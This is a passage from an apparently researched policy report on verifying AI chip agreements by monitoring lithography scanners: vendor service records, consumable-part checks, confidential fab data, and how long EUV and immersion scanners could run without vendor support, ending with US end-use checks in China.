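In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a similar arrangement for AI chips. Sensors such as power meters could measure a data centre's total activity, and secure computers could check whether the declared work adds up to that total. The researchers list the sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and models of power use as open problems, and expect a determined state to be able to circumvent such methods until research advances. Scanners should be easier to model because they repeat the same few movements, but someone would still have to build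 the meter and let experts try to defeat it.

Consumed parts provide a rough check on reported use that does not rely on the machine's data. A DUV laser's discharge chambers wear out with use. Cymer has offered a lower price on some new parts to customers who return the old ones, so it knows how many a fab has used. If a fab reported 40 billion pulses but bought enough chambers for 80 billion, it might be stockpiling spares or running an undeclared scanner.

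An EUV machine's collector, the mirror that gathers light from the plasma, could serve the same purpose. A conference abstract published by SPIE, the optics society, describes efforts to extend the collector's life towards a trillion pulses. At a typical 50,000 pulses a second, that is about 230 days of continuous operation. Parts wear at different rates, so this method could reveal an extra scanner but not a few hundred extra wafers. Independent suppliers and repair shops would also have to report their sales.

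### Protecting recipes and customer volumes

A fab's recipes contain years of work on improving its yield, and counts by mask could reveal how many chips each customer has ordered. The same files also contain vendors' secrets. ASML's *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic*, an article about remote repairs, calls security a concern "on both sides". Some fabs would first need to find out where their sensitive data is, since SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* reports that many lack accurate maps of where they store it and which vendors can reach it.

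Much of the problem would disappear if fabs reported only totals. Each month, a fab could give the inspectorate the number of exposures, pulses and operating hours for each scanner, without any recipes or customer names. As a limited commercial precedent, ASML disclosed in its strategic report for 2025 that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA EUV machines, but not how many each customer had run. Totals for a single fab are more sensitive because they show how busy it is, so the inspectorate should keep them confidential.

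Inspectors could check a total only by comparing it with the detailed logs, which could stay at the fab on a computer in a sealed cabinet. The computer would compare the logs, pulse meter readings and wafer records, and release only the number of unexplained exposures. Fab staff could review each report before it left but should not be able to stop it, and a missing report should trigger a visit.

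The comparison would take little computing power, since the fab in the example produces only about 1.3 million exposure records a month. Building a computer that both sides trusted would be harder. The fab would worry that the computer might leak secrets, and inspectors that the fab had tampered with it. Both should be able to examine the program and choose the hardware at random from a larger batch. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that rival states could jointly secure, but these haven't been built yet either.

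The secureWISE server shows that fabs will accept a third party's computer between their machines and a vendor. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor* advertises 20 years without a breach, although that is the seller's own claim. The server protects files in transit and controls who sees them, but it does not check whether their contents are accurate, so inspectors would need a separate system for that.

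Mask identifiers need more protection than totals because they point to particular products. The sealed computer could replace each identifier with a code by hashing it with a secret random number, as in the registry. Each mask would keep the same code, but inspectors could not tell whose mask it was. If one unknown design accounted for 5,000 wafers in a month, inspectors could ask to see a finished chip of that design. An AI processor would be easy to recognise, and the fab would not have to reveal its recipe or the customer's name.

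## Vendor service engineers as on-site observers

Inspectors might see a scanner four times a year, but the vendor's engineers see it far more often because they install, maintain and repair it. Their service records already identify the machine and the fab. An agreement could use these records as evidence that scanners are where their owners say they are. Engineers should not be asked to spy on customers, because that could get them arrested and would give fabs a reason to shut them out.

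### What service engineers do

Some engineers work at a single fab, while others travel to breakdowns, installations and relocations, according to ASML's *US Customer Support at a glance*. The work looks similar in China, where ASML's *Field Service Engineer*, a job posting for Dalian, describes an on-site role with 10% travel. The engineer agrees a time window with the customer, collects the parts and tools, and then does the maintenance or repair. Afterwards the engineer may write a work order, a field service report or a handover note for colleagues. Harder problems go to second-tier engineers, such as the one ASML sought in Guangzhou in another posting titled *Field Service Engineer*.

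DUV lasers have service engineers too. ASML's *Customer Support Engineer* describes a job that includes installing, upgrading and maintaining an assigned group of Cymer machines. Cymer belongs to ASML, so its records are not an independent check on ASML's. But if a scanner has a laser from Gigaphoton, the Japanese supplier, inspectors could compare service records from two unrelated companies.

ASML also moves scanners for customers. It plans the move, sends installation engineers and rents out the special tools. A fab that uses this service has to tell ASML about the move in advance, but a fab with something to hide would try to move the scanner without ASML's help.

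A stopped machine can cost a fab thousands of euros a minute, so ASML stores spare parts near its customers and meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. It also repairs more parts locally than it used to. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing* reports that the new centre replaces an older one in China. Returned parts are useful evidence because ASML can check what came out of a scanner as well as what went in. But if a part is repaired in Beijing, the part and perhaps the record of it may never leave China.

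### Staff numbers and visit frequency

About 10,000 of ASML's more than 44,000 employees work in customer support. Not all of them repair machines, since the figure includes specialists who help fabs get better results from their scanners.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed in July 2024 that the company still had employees inside Chinese customers' fabs (TrendForce, *ASML Might Not Be Able to Provide Advanced Chipmaking Maintenance Services*, 2024). The best guide to their number is an older figure from Yicai Global's *ASML Is Hiring in China as Dutch Chip-Making Gear Maker Expands*, which reported that more than half of ASML's 1,700 employees in China at the time were customer service engineers. *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company planned to hire about 300 more people there in 2026, including service and installation engineers.

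ASML does not publish how often its engineers visit each type of machine, but the staff numbers allow a rough estimate. At least 850 service engineers looked after about 1,400 machines in China, counting both scanners and measuring equipment. If each engineer worked 220 days a year and spent half of them at the machines:

850 × 110 / 1,400 ≈ 67 engineer-days per machine per year

That averages more than one a week, but machines vary widely. EUV scanners probably need the most attention, followed by immersion scanners in heavy use, while an old dry scanner that its owner maintains may get no visits. Installing new machines also takes some of this time, so the figure for routine service is probably lower.

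### What an engineer sees

No vendor publishes a list of what its engineers notice at work. The table is an inference from the jobs they do.

| Subject | What an engineer would normally see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number and software version of the serviced machine | Machines that the vendor does not service |
| Location | The fab and the bay | Other halls and buildings |
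| Modules | Parts that are missing, replaced or from another supplier | Modules behind panels that the job does not involve opening |
| Condition | Wear, faults and upgrades | Activity that the fab has deleted from the logs |
| Surroundings | Neighbouring machines, or an empty bay on the way in | Anything off the permitted route |
| Production | Whether the machine is running | Chip designs, customers and order sizes |

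Service engineers would be very good at spotting a scanner that someone had stripped for parts, because they have to make the machine work. But a fab would never call an engineer to repair a stripped scanner, and the owner of a secret fab would call one only if desperate for help.

### A guest with no right to look around

Service engineers enter a fab because the customer asked for help, whereas IAEA inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements that oblige the state to grant access, and have legal immunity for official acts. The customer chooses which machine the engineers work on and when, and can have them escorted to the bay and back. Engineers must also keep what they learn confidential. When Bloomberg asked ASML about its work at the Chinese memory maker Jinhua in 2018, a spokeswoman declined to discuss individual customers.

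Engineers can also leave when they are most needed. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* reports that ASML's staff left Jinhua within days of a US export ban. A system that relied on engineers instead of inspectors would have lost its observers just as relations broke down.

### Three ways to use service visits

The vendor could send inspectors an automatic record of each visit and each part it supplied. Alternatively, the treaty could oblige vendors to report a missing machine, or inspectors could accompany engineers on planned visits. The risks differ:

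| | Automatic records | Duty to report a missing machine | Accompanied visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the engineer | Low, since every visit produces the same record | High, since the fab could work out who reported it | Low, since the inspector makes the report |
| Conflict of interest | The vendor might leave out awkward entries | The vendor risks losing a customer by reporting | Small, if the inspector checks the machine personally |
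| Local law | The state must permit the data to leave | The state might treat the report as spying | The treaty gives the inspector legal protection |
| Reason to change technicians | Moderate | Strong | Moderate, since visits take longer |

### Automatic records

The automatic record needs only the scanner's serial number, the fab, the date, and the serial numbers of any major modules the engineer fitted or removed. It should leave out the engineer's name, fault descriptions and performance data. ASML's head office could extract these fields from its service database, so engineers would have no extra work.

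Such a record would show only that a scanner was present on a given date, and nobody would have to report one as absent. If a scanner went too long without a visit, the inspectorate would notice and send its own staff to look, so the fab could not blame any particular engineer for the inspection.

The inspectorate would have to decide how long a gap between visits is too long. If a visit takes two engineers two days, the estimate above gives each machine about 17 visits a year. If visits came at random, the chance that a healthy scanner had gone t years without one would be e^(−17t). At any time, about five of China's 340 or so immersion scanners would have gone three months without a visit purely by chance, and about 48 would have gone six weeks.

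Three months without service is therefore a workable limit, but it is no faster than the quarterly inspections proposed earlier. A six-week limit would be faster if inspectors could follow up easily, for example by reading an electronic seal remotely. Some healthy machines would go much longer without service than others, though, so each model and age group would need its own limit.

These service records could be useful even without a treaty. Chen's *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (2026) describes June's dispute over EUV machines. In that dispute, a dated service entry for each of the 314 operating machines would have been stronger evidence than ASML's word. ASML could commit to its service log with a monthly Merkle root, as it could for the registry.

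Parts orders are weaker evidence than visits. An ASML engineer who fits a part sees the machine, but if the fab's own staff collect the part, they could send it to a secret site while the order still lists the declared scanner. The record should therefore state who fitted the part, and the vendor should ask for the old one back. Much of the return system already exists, since ASML reuses 90% of the parts that return from customers and its own factories.

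### A duty to report missing machines

A duty to report would matter most when an engineer repairing one scanner noticed that the one beside it was missing. The engineer might be one of only a few vendor staff who had entered the building that week, so reporting anonymously would offer little protection.

Most of ASML's service engineers in China are probably Chinese citizens, since only 28% of ASML's employees worldwide are not nationals of the country where they work. If reporting on a fab got an engineer into trouble, ASML could fly a Dutch employee home, but a Chinese employee would have to stay and face the consequences. China's counter-espionage law, which was broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests, which could easily include the contents of an advanced fab. In March 2023 the authorities detained five Chinese employees of the Mintz Group,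 an American corporate investigations firm, and the last of them were not free until 2025. They were not service engineers, but their case shows the risk local staff can face when a foreign employer collects information about Chinese businesses.

The treaty could require each state to legalize the reports and protect the people involved. Honest states would probably comply, but a state that had just moved a scanner to a secret fab might still arrest the engineer on some other charge. It would be safer to put the legal duty to report on the vendor alone and trigger it only with information that engineers routinely record. For example, the work order could include a standard code for a visit that could not go ahead because the machine was not in its bay. Engineers should not be required to look at other machines.

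The vendor would still have a financial reason to keep quiet about its suspicions. ASML's total sales in 2025 exceeded its system sales by roughly €8 billion, most of it from service and upgrades. ASML might also exaggerate its suspicions about a customer that switched to a cheaper service firm. Inspectors should treat a vendor's report as a reason to visit, not as proof of a violation.

### Accompanied visits

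Inspectors would gain the most from joining an engineer who is already opening the machine for maintenance, because they could read the module numbers without stopping production a second time. One such visit per scanner per year would provide the yearly module check suggested earlier. If each visit took one inspector a day, covering the world's 1,400 to 2,300 EUV and immersion scanners would take that many inspector-days a year, or 10–16% of the time IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023.

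Emergency repairs are unsuitable for accompanied visits because keeping a broken scanner idle for a day while an inspector travelled to it would cost the fab almost €2.9 million, at €2,000 a minute. Planned maintenance gives inspectors time to arrange the trip, but it also gives the fab time to prepare, so accompanied visits should supplement unannounced ones.

The inspector should check the serial numbers personally and sign the report. The engineer would only open the panels and explain what was behind them. Vendors might object that an inspector could see their trade secrets, but the inspector does not need to see settings or test results and could leave once the numbers matched.

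### Private firms that already report to regulators

Aircraft maintenance is the closest precedent for a duty to report. US rules require approved repair stations, many of them private companies, to report serious failures and defects to the Federal Aviation Administration within 96 hours. The reports go into a wider national database, which investigators use to look for recurring faults. But in 1991 the US General Accounting Office found that the reporting programme's data were incomplete. Repair stations also have an easier task than scanner engineers would, because they mostly report equipment faults and rarely accuse a customer of breaking the law.

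Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat are a better test of conflicts of interest. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

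Scanner safeguards could copy only part of the Gujarat audit scheme. The inspectorate can't assign service firms at random when ASML is the only firm able to do much of the work. It could pay ASML's reporting costs, so that customers did not fund their own monitoring. It could also verify service records. For example, if an engineer recorded fitting a certain module in March, inspectors could look for it in April. But the Gujarat auditors worked under a government that wanted accurate results, which a government hiding scanners would not want.

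### When customers use their own technicians

A fab could avoid all of this if it stopped using the vendor's engineers. ASML already teaches customers some of the skills they would need. Its engineer in Dalian would train them in routine maintenance, and it runs a centre in Shanghai where customers' engineers learn to troubleshoot and maintain DUV machines.

In *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, says that servicing its machines in China lets the company know their true condition, and that if it left, another brand would take over the work immediately. He adds that this had already happened to equipment from some of ASML's peers, and the fabs kept running. Fouquet was arguing against an American ban on servicing, so he had reason to stress how easily customers could cope. @lithos_graphein reports that the Senate's version of the MATCH Act, attached to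 a defence bill, would ban servicing of immersion scanners in China.

The treaty should apply the reporting rules to anyone who services a registered scanner, including the fab's own staff, so that a fab cannot escape reporting by replacing the vendor's engineers. Records from the fab's own employees would still be little better evidence than its declaration. If a fab replaces the vendor's engineers, inspectors should therefore visit it more often and put more seals on its machines. The change should not count as a violation, because the fab might have good reasons for it, such as price or a foreign service ban.

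## How long scanners run without vendor support

A scanner in a secret fab would get no visits from its maker. A declared fab could also lose these visits if its own government expelled foreign engineers or a foreign government banned servicing. If scanners broke down within weeks of losing support, one missing machine would be much less dangerous than the earlier threshold calculation suggests.

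How long a scanner can run without vendor support probably depends on its type. EUV scanners would have serious problems within months. A fleet of immersion scanners could keep printing for years, with falling quality, if its owners had spare parts and skilled engineers. Both timelines are estimates, because ASML has never completely cut off a large fleet of either type.

### Stopping and slowing down

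A dead laser or a jammed stage stops a scanner at once, but many other faults leave it running with worse performance. Dimmer light lowers throughput because each exposure takes longer. A drifting position sensor worsens overlay, and particles in the immersion water cause faulty chips.

Fabs can work around a slow decline in scanner performance by accepting a lower yield, stripping and reprinting bad layers, or moving worn scanners to coarser layers. If ten of a fab's 20 immersion scanners drifted too far to print the finest layers, its output of 7 nm-class chips might fall by half while all 20 machines kept running. Inspectors would still have to count the ten worn scanners, because they could print coarser layers for a secret fab or supply it with parts.

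### EUV scanners

An EUV scanner makes light by vaporising tin droplets with a laser, and some of the tin lands on the collector, the mirror that gathers the light. A 1 nm layer of tin absorbs about 10% of EUV light (van Kampen, *EUV optics lifetime*, 2016). Where the tin is more than a few nanometres thick, the mirror reflects almost no light (*Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination*, 2020).

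Hydrogen flowing through the chamber carries away much, but not all, of the tin. *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources* (Panici and Ruzic, 2023) puts the typical interval between collector swaps at 100 billion pulses, or about 24 days of continuous firing. By then, the scanner's throughput has dropped by about half.

That interval reflects data from 2016, and ASML has since greatly improved the collectors. The wear rates below come from Fomenkov's *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (2019) and Fred Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. The calculated number of days assumes steady wear at 50,000 pulses a second.

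| Machine | Source | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Days of nonstop firing to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | Fomenkov | 0.6% | 19 |
| NXE:3350B | Fomenkov | 0.4% | 29 |
| NXE:3400B | Fomenkov | 0.15% | 77 |
| 2021 update | Chen | 0.05% | 230 |

Collectors now typically last well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. Lifetimes in months can mislead because early sources fired far less often. optiX fab (2013), which coats these mirrors, reported a record field lifetime of about 11 months, or 120 billion pulses. A source firing 50,000 times a second produces that many pulses in 28 days.

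A fab without ASML's help could keep using a fading collector and accept lower throughput, but replacing it would be much harder. The mirrors that optiX fab described were more than 660 mm across, and their layers had to be accurate to about 0.015 nm. The firm could strip and recoat used ones, so the work doesn't have to go through ASML, but very few companies could do it. The fab could also try cleaning the collector. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) describes tests in which plasma etching removed tin without taking the mirror out of the vacuum system.

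The droplet generator, which supplies the tin, is a more urgent problem. When it fails, the scanner has no light. Fomenkov gives its average runtime in 2019 as just over 700 hours, or about a month. EUV Litho, after a visit to see the machines, calls the generator a major source of downtime. It also describes a newer design that is easier to refill because it takes solid tin bars without losing vacuum. There is no public figure for how long current generators last before they need replacing.

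Newer machines are also quicker to repair. Fomenkov reports that swapping a collector took 120 hours on the NXE:3300B and 28 hours on the NXE:3400B. ASML hoped to cut this to under eight hours with the next model, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). A fab's own technicians could probably learn to do the swap, but they would still need a new collector.

Even ASML depends on TRUMPF, the German company that makes the laser, to keep the source running. TRUMPF trains ASML's staff to carry out more than 95% of service actions themselves and helps them with the rest by telephone. A fab that lost ASML's engineers would need TRUMPF's help with much more of the work, and an export ban would probably cover TRUMPF too.

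The scanner's other mirrors wear more slowly. Light reflects off about ten of them on its way to the wafer, and van Kampen calculates that a 1% loss at each would cut the machine's productivity by about 10%. One-fifth of an atomic layer of tin on each mirror is enough to cause this loss. The mirrors have to stay reflective for many years to be economical, so this kind of loss should matter less in the first year than a failed droplet generator.

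EUV machines need a lot of attention even with full support. In the second quarter of 2021 they were available between 75% and 95% of the time, according to Chen's summary of ASML's data. Evertiq's *ASML* claims they would stop working without their technicians. This is a trade journalist's judgement and gives no timescale, but it fits the known lifetimes. A fab with no spare droplet generators might lose most of its EUV capacity in one to three months, while one with a year's stock of spares and well-trained staff could last much longer.

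### Immersion scanners

Immersion DUV machines have no tin, plasma or vacuum optics to maintain. Panici and Ruzic put DUV downtime at less than 1% a year, compared with about 4% from collector contamination alone on older EUV machines.

The laser has the best-documented service life of any part. It sends electric discharges through gas in a chamber, and the chamber and nearby optics wear with every pulse. Cymer serviced its older immersion lasers every 30 billion pulses, which busy fabs reached in seven to eight months (Cymer, 2017). That is about four billion pulses a month, close to the rate in the earlier example of a fab with ten scanners. A redesigned chamber raised the limit to 40 billion pulses, or about ten months at that rate. Some other chambers last 60 to 70 billion pulses, which would be 15 to 17 months.

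These intervals show when an owner should replace parts to avoid an unplanned stop, but the laser may keep running past them. Owners can also extend the time by printing less. A scanner running at half the usual rate would take 20 months to reach 40 billion pulses. Between services, the laser needs fresh gas. Some models need it about once every billion pulses, or roughly once a week in a busy fab. Industrial gas companies could supply the gas without the toolmaker.

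Cutting off laser support would take cooperation between governments. Cymer is American, but ASML has also certified a light source from Japan's Gigaphoton for the NXT:2050i. A ban that covered only American and Dutch companies would leave some owners with another supplier.

ASML does not publish service intervals for the other main parts of an immersion scanner. The effects in this table are inferences from what each part does.

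| Part | What goes wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Projection lens | Years of 193 nm light slowly change the glass | Gradual loss of image quality |
| Wafer and mask stages | Motors, cables and position sensors wear or fail | A sudden stop, or worse overlay |
| Immersion hood, which holds the water under the lens | Seals wear, letting in bubbles and particles | More faulty chips |
| Wafer table | The surface wears where wafers rest on it | Focus and overlay errors |
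| Alignment and focus sensors | Coatings degrade and readings drift | Worse overlay, more reprinting |
| Calibration | Settings drift after repairs or temperature changes | Worse overlay until engineers correct it |
| Software and control computers | Boards fail, or the vendor's diagnostic tools become unavailable | Longer repairs, and sometimes a stop |

A lens failure would be the hardest to repair, since few companies can make the replacement, but lenses should fail least often. Calibration would be a problem much sooner. A fab can measure overlay on its finished wafers and correct some errors itself, but engineers have to realign the machine after fitting a new stage, and without the maker's procedures they would be working partly by trial and error.

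### Does maintenance have to happen every six months?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) claims that immersion scanners in China need specialised maintenance about every six months. It recommends that the United States and its allies stop ASML from providing this maintenance. The proposed MATCH Act would do the same.

AEI's only source for the interval is *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from CNAS, another Washington think tank. CNAS attributes the interval to one unnamed expert in chip manufacturing, so both publications rely on that expert's opinion. Both also argue for a servicing ban.

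The six-month interval is plausible, since Cymer's older schedule was seven to eight months and a very busy fab might have reached the limit sooner. Other parts of the scanner may have similar schedules. But the interval can't apply to all of ASML's visits, because the staffing estimate in the previous section implied more than one visit a month for an average machine.

The six-monthly service schedule does not show whether a scanner would fail if it missed a service. CNAS predicts that a cut-off would significantly degrade China's immersion fleet "in just a year", but it gives no failure rates. CNAS also says that only ASML can provide the maintenance, whereas AEI says that ASML "often" provides it. AEI's wording fits the other evidence better, because ASML trains customers' technicians in routine maintenance and its chief executive, who opposes a ban, expects other companies to take over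 the rest.

Servicing matters in the long run. CNAS estimates that continued support could extend a machine's life to as much as 30 years, so a ban on servicing might shorten the fleet's life considerably even if little changed in the first year.

### Fabs that lost their suppliers

A direct test of how long scanners run without vendor support seemed close in 2024, when Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Netherlands would let ASML's licences to service its best immersion machines in China expire at the end of that year. But Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* reports that ASML has continued servicing its DUV machines there. American rules restrict what US citizens and residents may service at advanced Chinese fabs, but they do not explicitly cover all service by foreign companies.

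The remaining evidence comes from four cases in which chipmakers lost some of their foreign suppliers.

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker, lost the most. In October 2018 the United States banned exports to it over alleged theft of trade secrets from Micron, an American competitor. Jinhua had a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month and was preparing for full production of about 60,000, according to Bloomberg. ASML's engineers abandoned work on a second line and left, and several American toolmakers also recalled their staff.

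Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that Jinhua was due to stop production by March 2019, about four months after the ban, because of a shortage of imported materials. Jinhua had also lost its technology partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which was developing the memory design, and more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan. Without materials or a finished design, the new fab would have stopped even if every scanner had worked, so the four months do not show how long scanners can run without vendor support.

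Jinhua later resumed operations, at least in part. Lu, in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers had arrived to help restart the fab and convert it to logic chips. In 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges. A forum user called PopularScience claims in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, without giving a source, that Jinhua now mass-produces 19 nm memory and planned to expand in 2026. If the fab restarted with its original scanners, they still worked after years of little use and no known ASML support.

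YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, was already in full production when new US rules took effect in October 2022. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from its fab, and that December the US government added YMTC to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. YMTC kept developing its products. TechPowerUp reports that TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, has since confirmed that YMTC ships flash memory with 292 layers. In May 2026 YMTC was preparing to list its shares (Global Times, *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs*, 2026), although it was still on the Entity List (Wccftech, *CXMT YMTC Removed From Pentagon List Opening Door for Chinese DRAM Adoption*).

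YMTC's success shows that an established fab can keep operating after American engineers leave. It is weaker evidence that scanners can run without vendor support. In 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but its other staff could still do some work in China. Flash memory also depends less on fine lithography than AI processors do. Manufacturers increase its storage capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which relies mostly on etching and deposition machines.

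Russian chipmakers have run older machines without official support for a longer period. They use ASML's PAS 5500 family, which dates from the 1990s, and Western sanctions cut off official support after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reported at least 170 imports of parts for ASML machines between then and December 2023, many of them through China. Russian fabs have kept producing, and in 2025 Russian developers announced their own lithography machine, with a resolution of only 350 nm.

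Sanctions did not stop Russia from importing scanner parts, but the imports do not show how well its scanners work, since one import could be a box of screws or a complete module. Russia's scanners are also a poor guide to how long immersion scanners would run without vendor support. They use no immersion water and print much coarser features, so they can tolerate overlay errors that would ruin a 7 nm-class chip. Their parts are also easier to find, since many of these machines have been sold used.

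The Russian chipmaker Angstrem and its affiliate Angstrem-T came under US export restrictions in 2016. Angstrem-T had bought a used production line from the American company AMD with a large loan from a Russian state bank. Sanctions made it harder to get technology and customers, but the project was already years late and deep in debt. Angstrem-T went bankrupt in 2019, and another company, NM-Tech, took over the plant. The older Angstrem factory kept making simple chips. Neither outcome is evidence of how long a scanner lasts without service.

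None of these fabs is known to have stopped because a scanner broke, which is mildly encouraging for a state planning to do without vendors. But none of them was using immersion scanners to make advanced processors without any help from ASML, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

### Upgrades with outside parts

The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs have been improving immersion scanners without relying on ASML to do the work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* describes the findings. SMIC and other state-backed companies had obtained wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems through secondary markets, some from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts.

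The fabs reportedly wanted better overlay, stability and throughput from ASML's NXT machines. Export rules let ASML perform basic maintenance on these scanners but not make major improvements. AEI repeated the claim in April 2026, writing that Chinese companies had bought the machines legally and then upgraded them. AEI's report cites the same Financial Times article elsewhere, so it may not be independent confirmation.

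If the account is accurate, it weakens the case that only ASML can keep these machines running. Engineers who can fit a better wafer stage and recalibrate the scanner can presumably also replace a broken stage. Governments would struggle to block these repairs, because an ordinary replacement part can look much like an upgrade.

However, neither Tom's Hardware nor AEI gives the number of upgraded scanners, the overlay they achieve or how often they break down afterwards. ASML was still servicing machines in China at the time, so its engineers may have been maintaining the rest of each scanner. CNAS says that China has few top lithography engineers, and that a servicing ban would force it to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones. The Shenzhen prototype project and the companies building immersion scanners already compete for these engineers.

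### A simple run-down model

A small model shows how much a scanner's running time without vendor support depends on spare parts. It is only an illustration, because toolmakers do not publish the necessary failure rates.

Suppose each scanner has λ failures a year that its owner cannot repair without a replacement module. Each time this happens, the owner either takes a module from a scanner that has already been retired or retires the broken machine. Each retired machine supplies working parts for m later repairs. Out of every m + 1 failures, therefore, one removes a scanner from the fleet and m do not. A fleet of N machines shrinks at this rate:

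machines lost per year = λN / (m + 1)

Because the loss is proportional to the number still running, the fleet declines exponentially. The time it takes to halve is:

half-life = 0.69 × (m + 1) / λ

With λ at 0.5, each scanner has one such failure every two years on average. If retired machines supply no parts (m = 0), the fleet halves in 1.4 years. If each one supplies parts for four repairs, the fleet halves in about seven years. The next table shows how the result changes with both assumptions.

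| Failures per machine per year (λ) | Half-life, m = 0 | Half-life, m = 1 | Half-life, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 years | 14 years | 35 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 7 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |

If λ were 0.5, 28 of China's roughly 340 immersion scanners would still be running after five years with m at 0, and 206 with m at 4. About 270 of them are NXT:1980i scanners, so their parts should be largely interchangeable, which favors the second outcome. The model also provides a check on CNAS's forecast of serious decline within a year. At the same λ, the fleet would shrink by 39% in that time if m were 0, but by only 10% if m were 4.

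Stockpiles would postpone the decline. With λ at 0.5, the Chinese fleet would need about 170 replacement modules a year, so a stock of 340 suitable modules, one per scanner, would keep every machine running for two years. With m at 4, the fleet would take nearly nine years to fall by half, including those two.

Some spare parts may already be in China, because ASML stores them near its customers. A fab has little reason to keep many of its own when delivery takes a day, but a government could seize the local warehouse in a crisis.

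Scavenging fails, however, if the same part breaks in every machine. If all the irreparable failures are in one type of sensor, for example, a retired scanner has no working sensor to supply to another. m then falls to 0, and the half-life returns to 1.4 years.

A part that wears out on a fixed schedule would limit operation even more. If nobody could get new laser chambers and each chamber lasted exactly ten months, the chambers in China's fleet would have an average of five months left when supplies stopped. That adds up to 1,700 machine-months, or about 142 machine-years. With λ at 0.5 and m at 4, the basic model allows 3,400 machine-years, about 24 times as many. Owners could move chambers between machines, but this would not increase the chambers' total remaining life.

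Laser chambers would probably run beyond their service limit with weaker light, and owners could reduce wear by printing only the most valuable layers. China's own immersion scanners also need lasers, so Chinese companies have a reason to learn to make or refurbish the chambers. A ban would work best against parts that wear out quickly, that every machine needs and that nobody in China can make.

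Inspectors could not ignore a missing immersion scanner on the assumption that it would soon break. In the model, a single scanner with no spares in a secret fab would last two years on average with λ at 0.5. In the low case of the earlier threshold calculation, it could support 72,000 AI chips a year, or about 144,000 over those two years, which is more than the upper figure of 100,000 in Baker's example of a violation.

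### Estimates by machine type

The ranges below combine the known part lifetimes, the experience of the four chipmakers and the run-down model. They assume that all vendors stop providing engineers, parts and software at the same time. The shorter end of each range is for owners with few spares and little experience, and the longer end is for a state that has prepared.

| Machine | First clear loss of performance | Half the fleet stopped | Confidence |
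|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Weeks to 6 months | 2 to 18 months | Medium for the first loss, low for the fleet |
| Immersion | 6 to 18 months | 2 to 10 years | Low |
| Dry DUV | 1 to 5 years | More than 10 years | Medium |

The immersion range is wide because a cut-off would also give China time to replace its losses. If China mass-produces immersion scanners within two to five years, as UBS forecasts according to TNW, domestic machines would start arriving well before the imported fleet had disappeared.

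The most useful missing evidence is how often each major module fails and what share of those failures customers' own technicians can repair. ASML's service records should contain both. It would also help to know how many spare modules Chinese fabs hold, whether anyone in China can refurbish a laser chamber, and how the upgraded scanners perform after a year without ASML's support. An inspectorate could collect some of this evidence at declared fabs by recording how long machines are idle for lack of parts.

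## Existing end-use checks on chipmaking tools in China

Officials from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, already visit Chinese sites to check on imported equipment. They do so under procedures that the US and Chinese governments agreed on in 2004. BIS has also approved some Chinese fabs in advance to receive American tools, on condition that they let its officials in.

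Scanner inspectors could learn from both arrangements, which show the terms on which China will admit foreign officials to commercial sites. However, BIS makes few visits, and finding a machine at the right address does not show which chips it is used to make.

### How the validated end-user programme works

An American supplier normally needs a licence to ship controlled equipment to China. Under the validated end-user programme, which BIS created in June 2007, the US government approves a site instead, and suppliers can then send it agreed goods without separate licences. The Export Administration Regulations set out the steps:

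1. **Application.** The company describes its business and owners, lists the goods it wants and gives the address where it will use them. It also explains how it will keep records, and agrees in writing to visits by US officials.
2. **Review.** A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments examines the company's civilian work and its record of obeying export rules. It may ask to see the site first. Approval takes a unanimous vote, but a majority can remove a company.
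3. **Permitted goods.** BIS publishes the approved company, sites and goods. The goods can include equipment, software and technical knowledge, but nothing that the US controls for missile or crime-control reasons. The company may not move them to an unapproved site without permission.
4. **Records.** Before the first shipment, the supplier obtains a signed promise from the company to follow the rules. Records must last five years.
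5. **Reporting.** Suppliers report each year what they sent to each approved company, with quantities and values.
6. **On-site review.** US officials can visit to compare the goods and records with the approval.

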